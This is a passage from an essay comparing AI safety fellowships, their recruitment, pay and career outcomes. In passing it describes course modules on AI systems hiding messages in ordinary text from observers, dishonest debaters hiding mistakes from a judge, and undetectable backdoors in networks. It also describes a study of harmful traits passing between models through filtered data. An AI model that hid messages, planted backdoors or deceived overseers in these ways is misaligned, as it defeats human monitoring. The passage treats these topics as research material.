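
He blamed the result on three choices, and the length of the programme was not one of them.

The first was where he had advertised. He had used websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, and concluded that there was "no way" he would have ended up with a linguist or a sociologist. This lesson is more reliable than the score of zero because it doesn't depend on how five people turned out. He noted that even PIBBSS, which had recruited much more widely, had trouble recruiting from the social sciences.

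He also thought he should have selected much harder for four traits: wanting to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible, coping with the emotional and financial difficulties of independent research, generating ideas of one's own, and being able to make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on these, but each had at least one trait to improve. Selecting for the second trait could exclude people who can't afford an insecure income, however good their ideas are.

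The third problem was the teaching, which had mostly consisted of discussing two of his own ideas about alignment and giving feedback. He now thought participants should have begun with an overview of existing research, structured exercises and an effort to find as many flaws as possible in current models of the problem. His first announcement had set aside a month for much the same thing.

This seems to conflict with his argument against mentoring, since a tour of the field could also teach newcomers its assumptions. But a participant who compares and criticizes ten approaches is probably less committed to any one of them than someone who spends three months helping a mentor with theirs. Knowing what researchers have already tried also helps participants do something different.

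### Why there was no second cohort

Before Refine began, Shimi wrote that if it succeeded, Conjecture would make repeating and expanding it a priority. Afterwards, he gave three reasons for stopping. Running it well enough to meet its aim would take more effort. MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers, was increasing the number of conceptual researchers and seemed willing to adopt some of his ideas. He also thought his team's research at Conjecture, on why alignment is hard and how to make progress on it, was more fundamental and more neglected than field-building.

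He had also come to doubt the aim itself, because training researchers to find new approaches leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought this could be sensible if there was plenty of time, or for people with no plan of their own. But he had a plan, and he considered himself worse at field-building than almost anyone he knew who did it. This is a good reason for Shimi to have stopped, but a much weaker argument against field-building by people who are good at it and have no such plan.

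### With or without a mentor

A commenter on *What I Learned Running Refine* questioned whether MATS could replace Refine, because their aims differed. MATS matched each newcomer with a mentor and put less emphasis on developing new research directions, although some mentors encouraged it. It had also recruited almost entirely from communities that already cared about AI safety. The commenter asked whether someone should now start a second Refine.

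Shimi replied that MATS was becoming broader. He had given its organisers material on how untidy most scientific progress has been and how useful mistakes can be, which he thought would counteract the influence of mentors a little. The main thing he expected MATS to lack was outreach to very different kinds of people, which he thought PIBBSS might provide. He also said that Refine had a much smaller gap to fill by the end of 2022 than when he had the idea for it. At that time, most of the other programmes did not exist or were not well established, and people outside America had nowhere to go in person.

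His answer deals with recruitment better than with mentoring. MATS and PIBBSS gave most newcomers a mentor, so neither tested whether people have more original ideas without one. Refine's participants had no specialist mentors and produced nothing radically new, but this was not a good test either, because most of them already knew the field and could have absorbed its assumptions before they arrived. The handful of PIBBSS fellows who worked without a mentor in 2023 came closer to a test, although the organisers had picked them because they could work independently. A fair comparison would randomly assign mentors to half of a group of similar newcomers.

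Others have since tried to train alignment researchers without relying on a single mentor for each. In 2026, 30 people spent a month thinking about the foundations of alignment at a seminar called AFFINE. Its organisers argue in *AFFINE* that there are too few good mentors, and that having one does not encourage newcomers to take enough initiative. Mentors gave talks and advice, but participants mostly taught each other, using an app where they could offer to explain a topic.

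At first, the participants suspected that they would be judged on their output after all, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers found it helped to say plainly that they wanted nothing that could be finished in a month. A month after the seminar, participants rated their likelihood of recommending it at an average of 9.1 out of 10, and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. The organisers admitted that they could not measure whether people had learned to think more freely, which was what they cared about most.

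Next time they plan to start by introducing the hard problems more deliberately, much as Shimi had concluded he should have done. They also want each participant to have one mentor to go to for open-ended guidance.

### Where the participants went

At least two of the five received money from the Long-Term Future Fund soon after Refine. Bergal and colleagues list a grant of $50,182 to Bricman in November 2022 for a year's work on making language models safer through debate, and one of $30,000 to Leake in February 2023 for six months of research on the mathematical foundations of alignment. Both areas were already established, which fits Shimi's judgement that the participants' ideas were not radically different.

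In *Orthogonal*, published in April 2023, Leake announced a new research organisation and wrote that it largely shared MIRI's view of the risk from AI. Her online profile lists her as its co-founder and head of research. Starting an organisation is more than most fellows do, but hers joined an existing school of thought, whereas Refine had set out to create new ones.

Linsefors, a physicist by training, has helped organise AI Safety Camp, a programme of group research projects that has run every year since 2017. In 2026 she was a mentor at AFFINE.

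## Iliad: short programmes for mathematicians and physicists

The organisers of the first PIBBSS summer found that outsiders' knowledge carried over most easily to theoretical questions. Iliad, a nonprofit for basic alignment research, looks mostly for mathematicians, theoretical physicists and theoretical computer scientists to work on such questions. It also holds conferences, supports new research groups and is starting a journal. For 2026 it offered a six-week research residency with PrincInt, a month-long course called the Intensive, and a three-month fellowship.

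### A residency that ends in a grant application

PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* invited PhD and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, theoretical physics, theoretical computer science and related subjects, as well as people with equivalent or much greater experience. The residency was due to run from 5 January to 13 February 2026 at LISA, the London office where PIBBSS fellows also work. Exceptional applicants could take part remotely if they had a university job to keep up. Pay ranged from $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority, or $1,000 to $2,500 a week, while a PIBBSS fellow gets a little over $900 a week plus help with housing.

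Each resident would have a mentor and could choose from 35 suggested topics, including voting theory and renormalisation, a method physicists use to describe a system at coarser and coarser scales. The organisers marked 20 topics as more developed and left the others for residents to shape.

Residents were meant to produce a research proposal, which Iliad would help them submit to funders such as Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. The aim was to secure another 6 to 24 months of funding, either for a new research group or for a project at PIBBSS, a university or elsewhere.

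This addresses a weakness of most short fellowships, which leave their fellows looking for a job. A summer paper may eventually help a physicist who has changed fields, but she needs a salary in the autumn. Academics also know how to write proposals, and a successful one can fund several people.

The residency also had an unusually clear measure of success, because outside funders would decide whether to fund each proposal. Their decisions are better evidence than an organiser's impression of "interesting progress", although two of the named funders had also supported PIBBSS and so were not complete outsiders. The design's weakness is its timing, since six weeks is short for learning a field and planning up to two years of work in it, and funders often take months to decide, so even a successful resident could have waited a long time for the money.

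As of early October 2026, almost eight months after the planned end, neither organisation appears to have published a list of residents, funded proposals or resulting papers, so it is impossible to tell whether the idea worked. MATS has since tried a more direct solution, its own residency, which supports researchers for 6 to 24 months.

### The Intensive and its syllabus

*Announcing*, Iliad's post inviting applications for the Intensive and the fellowship, describes the two together as an evolution of the residency "pilot". The Intensive is for teaching and the fellowship is for research, a split that makes sense because residents had to do both in six weeks.

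The first Intensive took place at LISA in April 2026. Iliad had promised to select for technical excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, but it accepted 16 of the 40 applicants. One person had taken courses in calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis. An organiser told them this would probably have been enough for the April cohort. He expected the bar to change as more people applied.

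Participants get $5,000 for travel and housing, plus lunch and dinner on weekdays. They work from 10 to 6, with about six and a half hours for lectures, reading, discussion, exercises and coding. Iliad describes the course as similar to ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills for alignment research, but with more mathematics and less coding. The June course was also in London. Iliad first announced the August course for London, but moved it to Berkeley and shortened it to three weeks, to follow its annual conference there.

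The April syllabus had 20 modules, one for each day, in five clusters.

The first cluster introduces alignment as two problems: choosing how an AI system should behave and getting it to behave that way. One module covers a standard training method in which people compare a system's answers and the system learns what they prefer. Participants prove that this method leads to the right objective if people's mistakes follow a particular pattern, where better answers are more likely to be picked. They then study how real people depart from this pattern, for example when an answer is too complicated to judge.

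The second cluster is about why deep learning works as well as it does. It includes singular learning theory, which the PIBBSS fellow Guillaume Corlouer tested, and methods for finding which training examples caused a model to behave in a certain way.

The third is about what networks represent internally. It covers interpretability and whether different minds form the same concepts. People value things like friendship and health, not arrangements of atoms, so human values would be much easier to convey to an AI system with similar concepts.

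The fourth covers agents that pursue long-term goals, from the basics of reinforcement learning to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

The last cluster covers safety guarantees and their limits. In a proposal called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. Participants prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can settle any question that a computer could answer with modest memory, even if the computer would need far more time than the judge has. Real debaters are not perfect, and a dishonest one may hide a mistake in an argument too complicated to check. Another module covers messages that AI systems could hide in ordinary text. To hide 100 random bits so well that no observer could detect them, two systems must already share at least 100 secret random bits. If the observer has limited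 computing power, the systems can share fewer.

### An example from probability theory

A mathematician may already know much of the material in the module on computational mechanics. The module covers what a network should keep track of if it predicts a sequence nearly as well as possible.

Suppose a machine repeatedly prints a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin toss, written as 0 or 1. Anna starts reading at a random point, so she thinks each of the three is equally likely to come next. She reads a 1. It was either the fixed 1 or a coin toss, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely because the coin gives a 1 only half the time. So she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the coin toss comes next and a 1/3 chance that the fixed 0 does. Then she reads a 0. The coin toss was twice as likely to come next, but it gives a 0 only half the time, so this 0 is equally likely to be the coin toss or the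 fixed 0. The next symbol is therefore equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

Ben has read a 0 and then a 1. The 0 can't have been a coin toss, because the fixed 0 would have followed it, so he knows the coin toss comes next.

Anna and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that the next symbol is a 1. But Anna thinks there is a 75% chance that the symbol after that is a 1, while Ben is certain it will be a 0.

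Each of these beliefs is a set of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Ben's belief is at a corner, Anna's is halfway along one side, and the belief of someone who has read nothing is in the centre. A mathematician who has studied hidden Markov models, which describe sequences that depend on an unseen state, can calculate all of these points without looking at a network. The points give researchers a precise prediction of what they should find inside the network.

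Iliad has participants design their own sequences and study evidence that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, arrange their internal activity in the predicted shape. This wasn't obvious in advance, because developers train transformers to predict the next symbol, and Anna's and Ben's beliefs are equally good for that. A transformer can also look back at the whole sequence at any point instead of storing a belief about it.

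The result matters for safety because a model's next word may reveal little about what it will do later. The mathematician still has to learn how to train a network and record its activity, and the Intensive sets aside a day for this. The calculation also requires knowing the process that generated the data, and nobody can write down the process behind English text.

### How the course went

The organisers report that the April participants liked the course overall and would recommend it, but that the teaching was uneven and not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics. The organisers give no scores and have not said what the participants did next. It is too early to know who will stay in the field.

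The course materials, which about 20 people helped to develop, are public, so outsiders can judge the content. One reader objected to a passage on coherence arguments and was surprised that it did not cite a well-known criticism. Elliott Thornley had disputed arguments of this kind during the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship. Another module examines what happens when some of the usual assumptions about preferences are dropped, but the omission suggests that philosophers' work doesn't automatically reach the mathematicians who study the same question.

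### The fellowship

The first Iliad Fellowship, a collaboration with PrincInt, offered three months of individual research with a mentor in London from June to August 2026. It was more selective than the Intensive, and people who did very well in the Intensive had a chance of moving on to it. Iliad wanted the sort of people who have or are doing a doctorate in a mathematical subject, but did not require one.

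The announcement gave no figure for the summer fellows' pay. According to Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), fellows in the next cohort, from September to December, get $6,000 a month for travel and housing, and Iliad will select applicants for its autumn programmes on "estimated mathematical strength". Mathematical strength is easier to judge than originality or commitment, but it is a poor guide to whether someone will stay in AI safety.

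The autumn fellowship has kept the residency's main idea. According to an AI-written job listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, fellows develop a research proposal and get help seeking 6 to 24 months of further funding. The listing also gives a PhD or postdoc as a requirement, contrary to what Iliad said about the summer cohort.

Iliad is growing quickly. Iliad (2026) announced three more fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December, explaining that "timelines are short". If all go ahead, it will have started five cohorts and six Intensives by the end of the year. At 16 people each, the Intensives alone would have taught 96 people, and Iliad has considered cohorts of up to 30.

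Iliad does not appear to have published the names, projects or papers of its summer fellows. It is too soon to expect papers, but reasonable to expect a list of projects. In June, Iliad was still looking for a fellowship director, whose duties would include keeping in touch with alumni, so better evidence of results may come later.

### Two years in Toronto

The postdoctoral posts that PrincInt advertised with the Fields Institute give mathematicians far more time. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* describes two-year positions on the mathematical foundations of interpretability, open to people with a PhD in mathematics, statistics, physics, computer science or neuroscience. Several of the suggested topics come from physics, such as mean field theory, which replaces the effects of a huge number of interacting parts with an average and can make a very wide neural network simple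 enough to analyse. Postdocs have access to mentors in mathematics and in AI safety.

Two years is long enough to publish in a new subject before looking for the next job, and a postdoc at a respected mathematics institute looks good on an academic CV. But the posts depend on the programme getting funding, and the institute's page does not list any appointees.

The institute also provides the clearest sign so far of a former fellow bringing other people into the field. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a Toronto mathematician who was a PIBBSS fellow in London in summer 2024, is teaching a graduate course there on mathematics for AI safety from September to December 2026. Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* gives a limit of 60 students and lists the Iliad curriculum first among its suggested readings. Students are graded on a project that should make a new contribution to the field.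 If even a few of them continue in AI safety, Liokumovich's fellowship will have influenced several careers besides his own.

### Does the field need more theorists?

Much AI safety research is experimental. Researchers train or test a model and see what it does, which tells them only about the situations they tried. This may not be enough to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. One of the Intensive's modules covers work by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues on hiding a backdoor in a simple network so that even someone who can inspect every part of it cannot detect it, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Showing that this is possible takes a proof, because testers could examine such a network for years, find nothing and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

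Theory also allows researchers to study systems that do not exist yet. *Math for AI safety* (2026) offers mathematicians open problems as a way into the field, so they can start without a fellowship. A related online collection gives verdicts on submitted solutions and includes computer-checked proofs. This partly addresses the problem Adam Shimi described, that newcomers rarely get feedback, but a computer can check only whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem matters.

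The strongest argument against recruiting for theory is that guarantees about real models have been very hard to obtain. The Intensive itself teaches that worst-case proofs about a network's behaviour become vacuous even for simple models, guaranteeing, for example, only that a model is right at least 0% of the time. Theories of learning may also fail to match what training does, as Corlouer's simulations suggested.

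Iliad cites short timelines as a reason to recruit people sooner, but they are also a reason to prefer research that produces useful results quickly. A postdoc who starts in late 2026 will finish in late 2028, and a theory that still needs ten more years of work at that point would come too late to help with systems built before 2030. If Iliad is right about timelines, it should favour topics like computational mechanics, where researchers can test a prediction on a small network within weeks, over topics that need a complete theory of agents first.

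AI systems are also getting better at mathematics. Someone who asked whether a physics degree and some proof-based courses were enough for Iliad's programmes was told that they were and, jokingly, that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could fill in the rest. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that OpenAI claimed in May that one of its models had made an important discovery in geometry. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July, had tried to solve the problem and called the result "a really impressive piece of work".

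If AI systems can prove theorems, skill at proving them is a weaker reason to recruit someone. The field would still need mathematicians to decide which theorems would make AI safer and whether the theorems' assumptions hold for real models. This is a different skill from the mathematical strength that Iliad selects for, and people probably learn it best by working with those who build and test models. Mathematicians can also become experimenters, so the field can recruit them without committing to theory.

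Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute seems to take this view. It has an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving and plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with the engineers and researchers who develop the most advanced models.

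## Fellowships open to every background: MATS, GovAI and the AI companies

Iliad recruits mathematicians and physicists, and PIBBSS recruits people who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society. Several larger fellowships accept people from any discipline and choose them for how well they suit a mentor, a policy question or a company's research. Physicists, philosophers and lawyers get into these programmes too, and if enough do, AI safety may not need separate programmes to find them.

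It is hard to say how many fellows come from other disciplines, because the organisers mostly describe backgrounds in general terms and don't give the share from outside computer science. The best guides are the selection criteria and the careers of individual fellows.

### Apprenticeship at MATS

MATS works like an apprenticeship. Each scholar, as MATS calls its fellows, joins an established alignment researcher and usually works on something close to that mentor's research. Mentors have a large say in who gets in. The fifth programme, in the winter of 2023–24, had 20 mentors for 63 scholars.

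An outsider's discipline therefore matters only as far as a mentor can use it. Suppose an ecologist applies to a MATS mentor who studies the internals of language models. Her chances depend mainly on whether she can program and run experiments, and her knowledge of ecosystems may never come up. At PIBBSS, she would work out a project with the organisers and find a mentor to suit it. A MATS project is more likely to produce a result that somebody in the field wants, but less likely to draw on ecology.

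One alumnus wrote that the most valuable part of MATS was quickly absorbing how experienced alignment researchers see the world. Adam Shimi started Refine because he worried about newcomers doing this. Absorbing those views helps someone who wants a job in an existing research team, but it is a drawback if newcomers are meant to question the field's assumptions.

MATS scholars also tend to be earlier in their careers than PIBBSS fellows. In the winter of 2023–24, 48% of MATS scholars were still studying for a degree and only 10% had a PhD, whereas the typical 2023 PIBBSS fellow was finishing a PhD or already a postdoc. A recent physics graduate who joins MATS has changed fields, but has little experience of physics research to apply to AI safety.

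Many MATS scholars had already decided to work on alignment. When MATS asked what they might have done that winter without the programme, allowing more than one answer, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment. By contrast, only four of the 20 fellows in the first PIBBSS cohort had technical experience with AI risk.

The programme has grown. Its first four rounds had about 157 alumni, or 39 a round, judging from the response rate MATS gave for a later survey. The fifth round was more than 50% larger than that average. Some scholars stay on for a four-month extension in London, in Berkeley or remotely. MATS expanded the extension from 26 to 36 people after the fifth round. Of these scholars, 75% published their results as a paper, a forum post or code, and 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference.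 That is about 15 of the 36, and the extra months probably helped.

MATS paid $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023, and 30% of the alumni it surveyed said they would have come without pay. Because of such feedback, it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the following winter. The cut makes sense for a programme full of students and recent graduates. But the survey is weak evidence of what a lecturer with a family would need, because it left out lecturers who could not afford to come. The Center for AI Safety, which wanted professors as well as students, offered its philosophers more than twice as much as MATS.

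### What MATS alumni were doing in 2024

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ended in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or AI control (research on preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it has the wrong goals). Another 29% did alignment research independently. MATS counts both groups as working on alignment, for a total of 78%.

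The 72 replies came from only 46% of the alumni. If none of the other 85 or so still worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. It is probably below the 78% among those who replied, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about their career in it.

The 29% who worked independently are also hard to classify, because independent research can mean a well-funded year on one's own project or a gap between jobs. One respondent had spent years applying for AI safety positions that fitted their constraints, and found living on short-term grants too stressful. The number of these people who find a lasting position depends partly on how many jobs the field can offer.

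Since MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Respondents credited MATS with improving their skills (49%) and with giving them something employers would recognise (38%).

By the time of the survey, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common form was a post on LessWrong, the rationalist community's forum, so the figure is not comparable with the philosophy fellowship's journal articles. Of the respondents who answered a question about MATS's role, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. These are their own guesses, with no comparison to similar people who did not take part.

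Although MATS is an apprenticeship, much of its value seems to come from the other participants. Alumni rated their peers slightly above their mentors, with 82% calling their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Mentors who had little time or experience tended to provide less value. The peer ratings support bringing fellows together in one place, as PIBBSS has done since 2023, and are encouraging for programmes that can't find enough mentors.

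The survey report gives degrees but not disciplines, so it does not show whether people from other fields did better or worse. Its comments do show several ways in which academics combined the programme with a university career:

- One returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a doctoral project.
- Another had a postdoctoral job on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time.
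- A third got more people at their university interested, and their adviser was about to offer a course on safety.

A fourth said that taking time away for something unrelated to their PhD had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor. This is a small example of how universities penalize people who change subject, and it may matter more to a student who depends on a supervisor's reference than to a professor.

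### GovAI: policy research on a topic of one's own

GovAI's fellowship is for research on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company policies that influence how people develop and use AI. Fellows choose their own topics. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, they spend the first two weeks exploring the field and then settle on a proposal with a supervisor from GovAI's team or network. They may produce a journal article, a report, a newspaper opinion piece or a blog post. They receive £12,000 for the three months, help with travel to London, and weekday lunches.

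Political scientists, economists and lawyers can do this work with the methods they already have, as Gabriel Weil did at PIBBSS. That makes it more realistic for them to produce something useful in three months.

GovAI's call for applications to its *Winter Fellowship 2026* named eight relevant disciplines: political science, public policy, economics, history, sociology, philosophy, law and computer science. The 2027 call instead gives examples of useful expertise. It keeps public policy, political science, economics and computer science, but replaces history, sociology, philosophy and law with biosecurity, cybersecurity, China studies and risk management. GovAI stresses that the list is far from complete, but the change suggests that it now thinks more about what policymakers need to know than about academic disciplines.

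The earlier list overlaps with the groups that PIBBSS found hardest to recruit. One possible reason is that GovAI was a more obvious place for them to go, with colleagues who work on similar questions.

GovAI described its summer cohorts in almost the same words in its *Summer Fellowship 2023 Wrap Up* and *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*. Fellows came from a variety of disciplines, and some moved into entirely new intellectual territory while others extended their earlier work. The descriptions don't give numbers, but they show that GovAI accepts people who change subject as well as those who continue in their own.

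One recent GovAI fellow, Michael Bennett, worked in political philosophy for ten years and taught at Nottingham Trent University before he changed field. He had begun the move by 2025, when he took part in SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs newcomers with AI safety mentors. According to GovAI's *Michael Bennett*, he was a fellow in winter 2026 and studied the political consequences of AI-driven job disruption in Britain. He now helps to run the UK fellowships.

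### Eighteen thousand applications

GovAI has become very hard to get into. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives the figures for 2023 and 2024, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025. The number of fellows in 2023 is calculated from GovAI's statement that it had 36 fellows in 2024, 50% more than the year before.

| Year | Applications | Fellows | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|
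| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 28 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 269 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 222 |

The director's note in the 2025 report gives 74 fellows instead of 81, which would mean 243 applications per place. GovAI planned for about 100 fellows in 2026.

These numbers cast doubt on recruiting by discipline. PIBBSS advertised to chosen fields in 2022 and got 121 applications. If only 1% of GovAI's applications in 2025 came from academics in the humanities and natural sciences, that would be 180 applications. GovAI also noticed more mid- and late-career people who wanted to move from neighbouring fields. AI had become much more prominent since 2022, so PIBBSS might also have attracted far more applicants by 2025. But that would also weaken the case for recruiting from chosen fields, since people now apply without being sought out.

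GovAI looks for clear and even-handed research, relevant expertise, good judgement about which questions to pursue, and openness to feedback. Applicants to the research track submit a written application, and those who pass the first screening take an automated test of abstract reasoning that lasts about 20 minutes. They then face a paid work test, an interview and reference checks. An organisation can't read 18,000 applications closely, and an automated test is a quick way to compare people from different fields, but it doesn't measure what someone has learned from ten years of studying history or law. A specialised programme can assess how good a historian is at history and whether her knowledge would help with AI safety.

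GovAI can sometimes adjust the fellowship for senior candidates who cannot move to London for three months. In 2025 it also ran a remote, part-time course in AI policy over twelve weeks, designed to fit around academic and other work. Sixteen people completed it, and 90% of those who answered a survey said they would strongly recommend it. The course takes much less of an academic's time than a fellowship, but it doesn't produce a research project.

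GovAI also has a new applied track for work other than research. Applicants can come from communications, operations, events or fundraising. GovAI introduced the track because AI governance organisations increasingly need such staff. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, GovAI or a partner organisation proposes the project, and the partners in summer 2026 included the UK's AI Security Institute. An academic who wants to leave research can use the track to try other work in the field.

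### What became of GovAI's fellows

GovAI published two kinds of outcome data within a year, and the later kind is much better. In its first comprehensive alumni survey, in 2024, the average respondent estimated that the fellowship had brought their career forward by one year and increased their future impact by 50%. Respondents can't observe their future impact or what it would have been without the fellowship. Those who enjoyed the fellowship and got a good job soon afterwards would probably give a high estimate regardless of how much it had helped them.

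The 2025 report instead states that about 60% of alumni had settled into a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship ended. Most of the rest were in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including other parts of AI safety. GovAI had just built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers. If the 60% figure comes from that database, it depends much less on who chose to answer a survey than MATS's figure does.

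GovAI's 60% is lower than MATS's 78%, but it uses a stricter definition. It excludes people in temporary roles, doctoral students, and fellows who went into technical AI safety, while MATS counts interns and people who work independently. GovAI looks better when compared with the closest figure in MATS's survey, the 49% with a job or internship. However, GovAI's fellows were already likely to stay in the field, because it selects for "a serious interest in using your career to contribute to AI governance".

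The 60% is only a rough guide for an academic changing fields, because it covers both a policy graduate who had always planned to work in government and a philosopher who gave up a lectureship. GovAI could use its new database to calculate separate figures for academics from other disciplines.

### ERA in Cambridge

ERA runs a similar programme in Cambridge, with projects in both technical AI safety and governance. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists Adam Dionne, a doctoral student in applied physics at Harvard who models the collective behaviour of ants, cells and centipedes. He fits PIBBSS's description of its ideal recruit almost perfectly, and his interests are close to those of Matthew Lutz, the PIBBSS fellow who had studied army ants. But Dionne's project at ERA was about safety frameworks for future AI companies.

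ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists an Oxford mathematics undergraduate who had already worked on AI control with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. She too comes from outside computer science, but counting fellows by discipline alone would not distinguish her from a student in the same department who was new to AI safety.

An earlier list, ERA's *Our Fellows*, includes a project by Madeline Proctor, who was studying social studies at Harvard. She mapped the political considerations for a system of strict liability and expanded punitive damages for advanced AI in the United States. These are the two main parts of Weil's proposal, so his legal ideas seem to have influenced a student's project at another fellowship. If so, his time at PIBBSS had an effect that no survey of PIBBSS alumni would show.

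ERA has supported more than 200 fellows. Its *Alumni outcomes* page lists 27 alumni who work on reducing risks from the most advanced AI, at organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute, the RAND Corporation and GovAI. That is at most 13.5% of its fellows, but ERA presents the list as a selection, so the true share is presumably higher. The list is also partly out of date, as it places Claire Dennis at GovAI although, according to a profile on the same page, she now works at Microsoft. One alum from 2023 thought it highly likely that they would not have been in their current position without the fellowship, but ERA chose which comments to print.

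Some alumni go on to another fellowship before they find a job. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis of about 650 people from several programmes, found that 20.2% of ERA fellows did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 11.1% on average. Only 9.5% had done one before. The analysis also found 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI. A second fellowship is sensible for someone who needs more than one summer to change field, but programmes then count some of the same people, so adding up their alumni would overstate how many people the field has gained.

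### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic started its fellowship as a pilot with places for 10 to 15 people to work full-time on AI safety for six months, whatever their previous experience. It did so because earlier collaborations had persuaded it that supporting newcomers could speed up its own safety research. The fellowship now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025.

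Anthropic says it cares much more about whether applicants can do research than about their credentials. Applicants do not need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. Successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and "other quantitative backgrounds". The fellowship is open to many outsiders, but its focus on quantitative backgrounds and experiments makes it a poor fit for most of the philosophers, lawyers and sociologists that other programmes recruit.

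Fellows also have less freedom to choose their subject than at GovAI. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects that match the company's priorities, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. In one project, fellows trained a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The same thing happened with harmful traits, even after the fellows strictly filtered the data, but only when both models started from the same base model. A physicist who learned to train language models could do this kind of work well. Like Matthew Clarke at PIBBSS, she would contribute general experimental skill rather than ideas from her own field.

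Over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, and at least one project proved useful very quickly. A fellow developed a way to block whole classes of new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic says this became a key part of the protections for its more capable models. Few other fellowships have produced research that a company is known to have used in a real product, although Anthropic is judging its own programme here.

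The Anthropic fellowship is also expensive. Fellows receive $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, or about $67,000 over four months. Computing power costs roughly another $15,000 a month. Each fellow therefore costs about $127,000 before mentors' time, more than three times the estimate for a PIBBSS fellow. Nearly half of that is for computing power, which a philosopher would hardly use.

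### When a fellowship is also a hiring route

A claim that over 40% of Anthropic's first cohort of fellows joined the company has circulated widely. Anthropic's current figure for fellows from past cohorts is "over 35%". Both figures can be correct if later, larger cohorts had a slightly lower rate. If about 150 of the 200 fellows had finished, more than 50 of them would now work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic. The company says it has helped many more do such work elsewhere, but gives no number.

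This is stronger evidence of usefulness than most programmes have. After working with a fellow for four months, Anthropic knows far more about them than interviews would reveal, and it bears the consequences of a bad hire. Its decision to hire is therefore more convincing than a mentor's score in a survey. A job offer from the same organisation also means the fellow doesn't have to worry about what to do when the stipend ends.

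However, the share of fellows Anthropic hires depends on how many people it wants to employ as well as on how good the fellows are. A fast-growing company could hire 35% of a fairly ordinary cohort. Anthropic also has good reason to admit people it would like to employ. Some of them could probably have got a job there by applying directly, in which case the fellowship served as a long, well-paid assessment.

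Fellows who hope a company will hire them also have reason to choose projects it values and to avoid ones that criticise its approach. This matters most for people from other disciplines, since programmes such as PIBBSS and the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship invited them partly to question the field's assumptions. A physicist who joins Anthropic stays in AI safety but is unlikely to teach it to other physicists, whereas Yevgeny Liokumovich, who kept his university post after PIBBSS, can teach it every year.

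### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI lists social science among the backgrounds it welcomes for its fellowship, but Anthropic does not. The others on OpenAI's list are computer science, cybersecurity, privacy and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers). OpenAI (2026) announced the fellowship in April as a pilot for researchers from outside the company. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Like Anthropic, OpenAI puts research ability and technical judgement ahead of credentials.

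Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers. Each should produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems). The priority areas include ethics and the misuse of AI as well as more technical subjects such as robustness. A social scientist could, for example, study how people come to rely on an AI agent's advice. But OpenAI prefers work that is "empirically grounded" and "technically strong", so a purely conceptual project is probably less likely to be accepted.

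Fellows receive credits for using OpenAI's models but have no access to its internal systems. They can test the models as an outside customer could, but they cannot examine how the company trains them or what it decides before a release. This limits what a newcomer can learn from being close to an AI company. It may also make the fellows somewhat more independent, since they do not rely on confidential information that OpenAI could stop them from publishing.

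The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after the New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two teams working on the risks of very advanced AI. A programme with mentors, funding and a workspace takes longer than a few hours to arrange, so the timing does not show that the fellowship was a response to the article. But outside fellows on five-month projects cannot replace permanent safety teams, which can follow a model through its development and object before its release.

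## Would the fellows have entered the field anyway?

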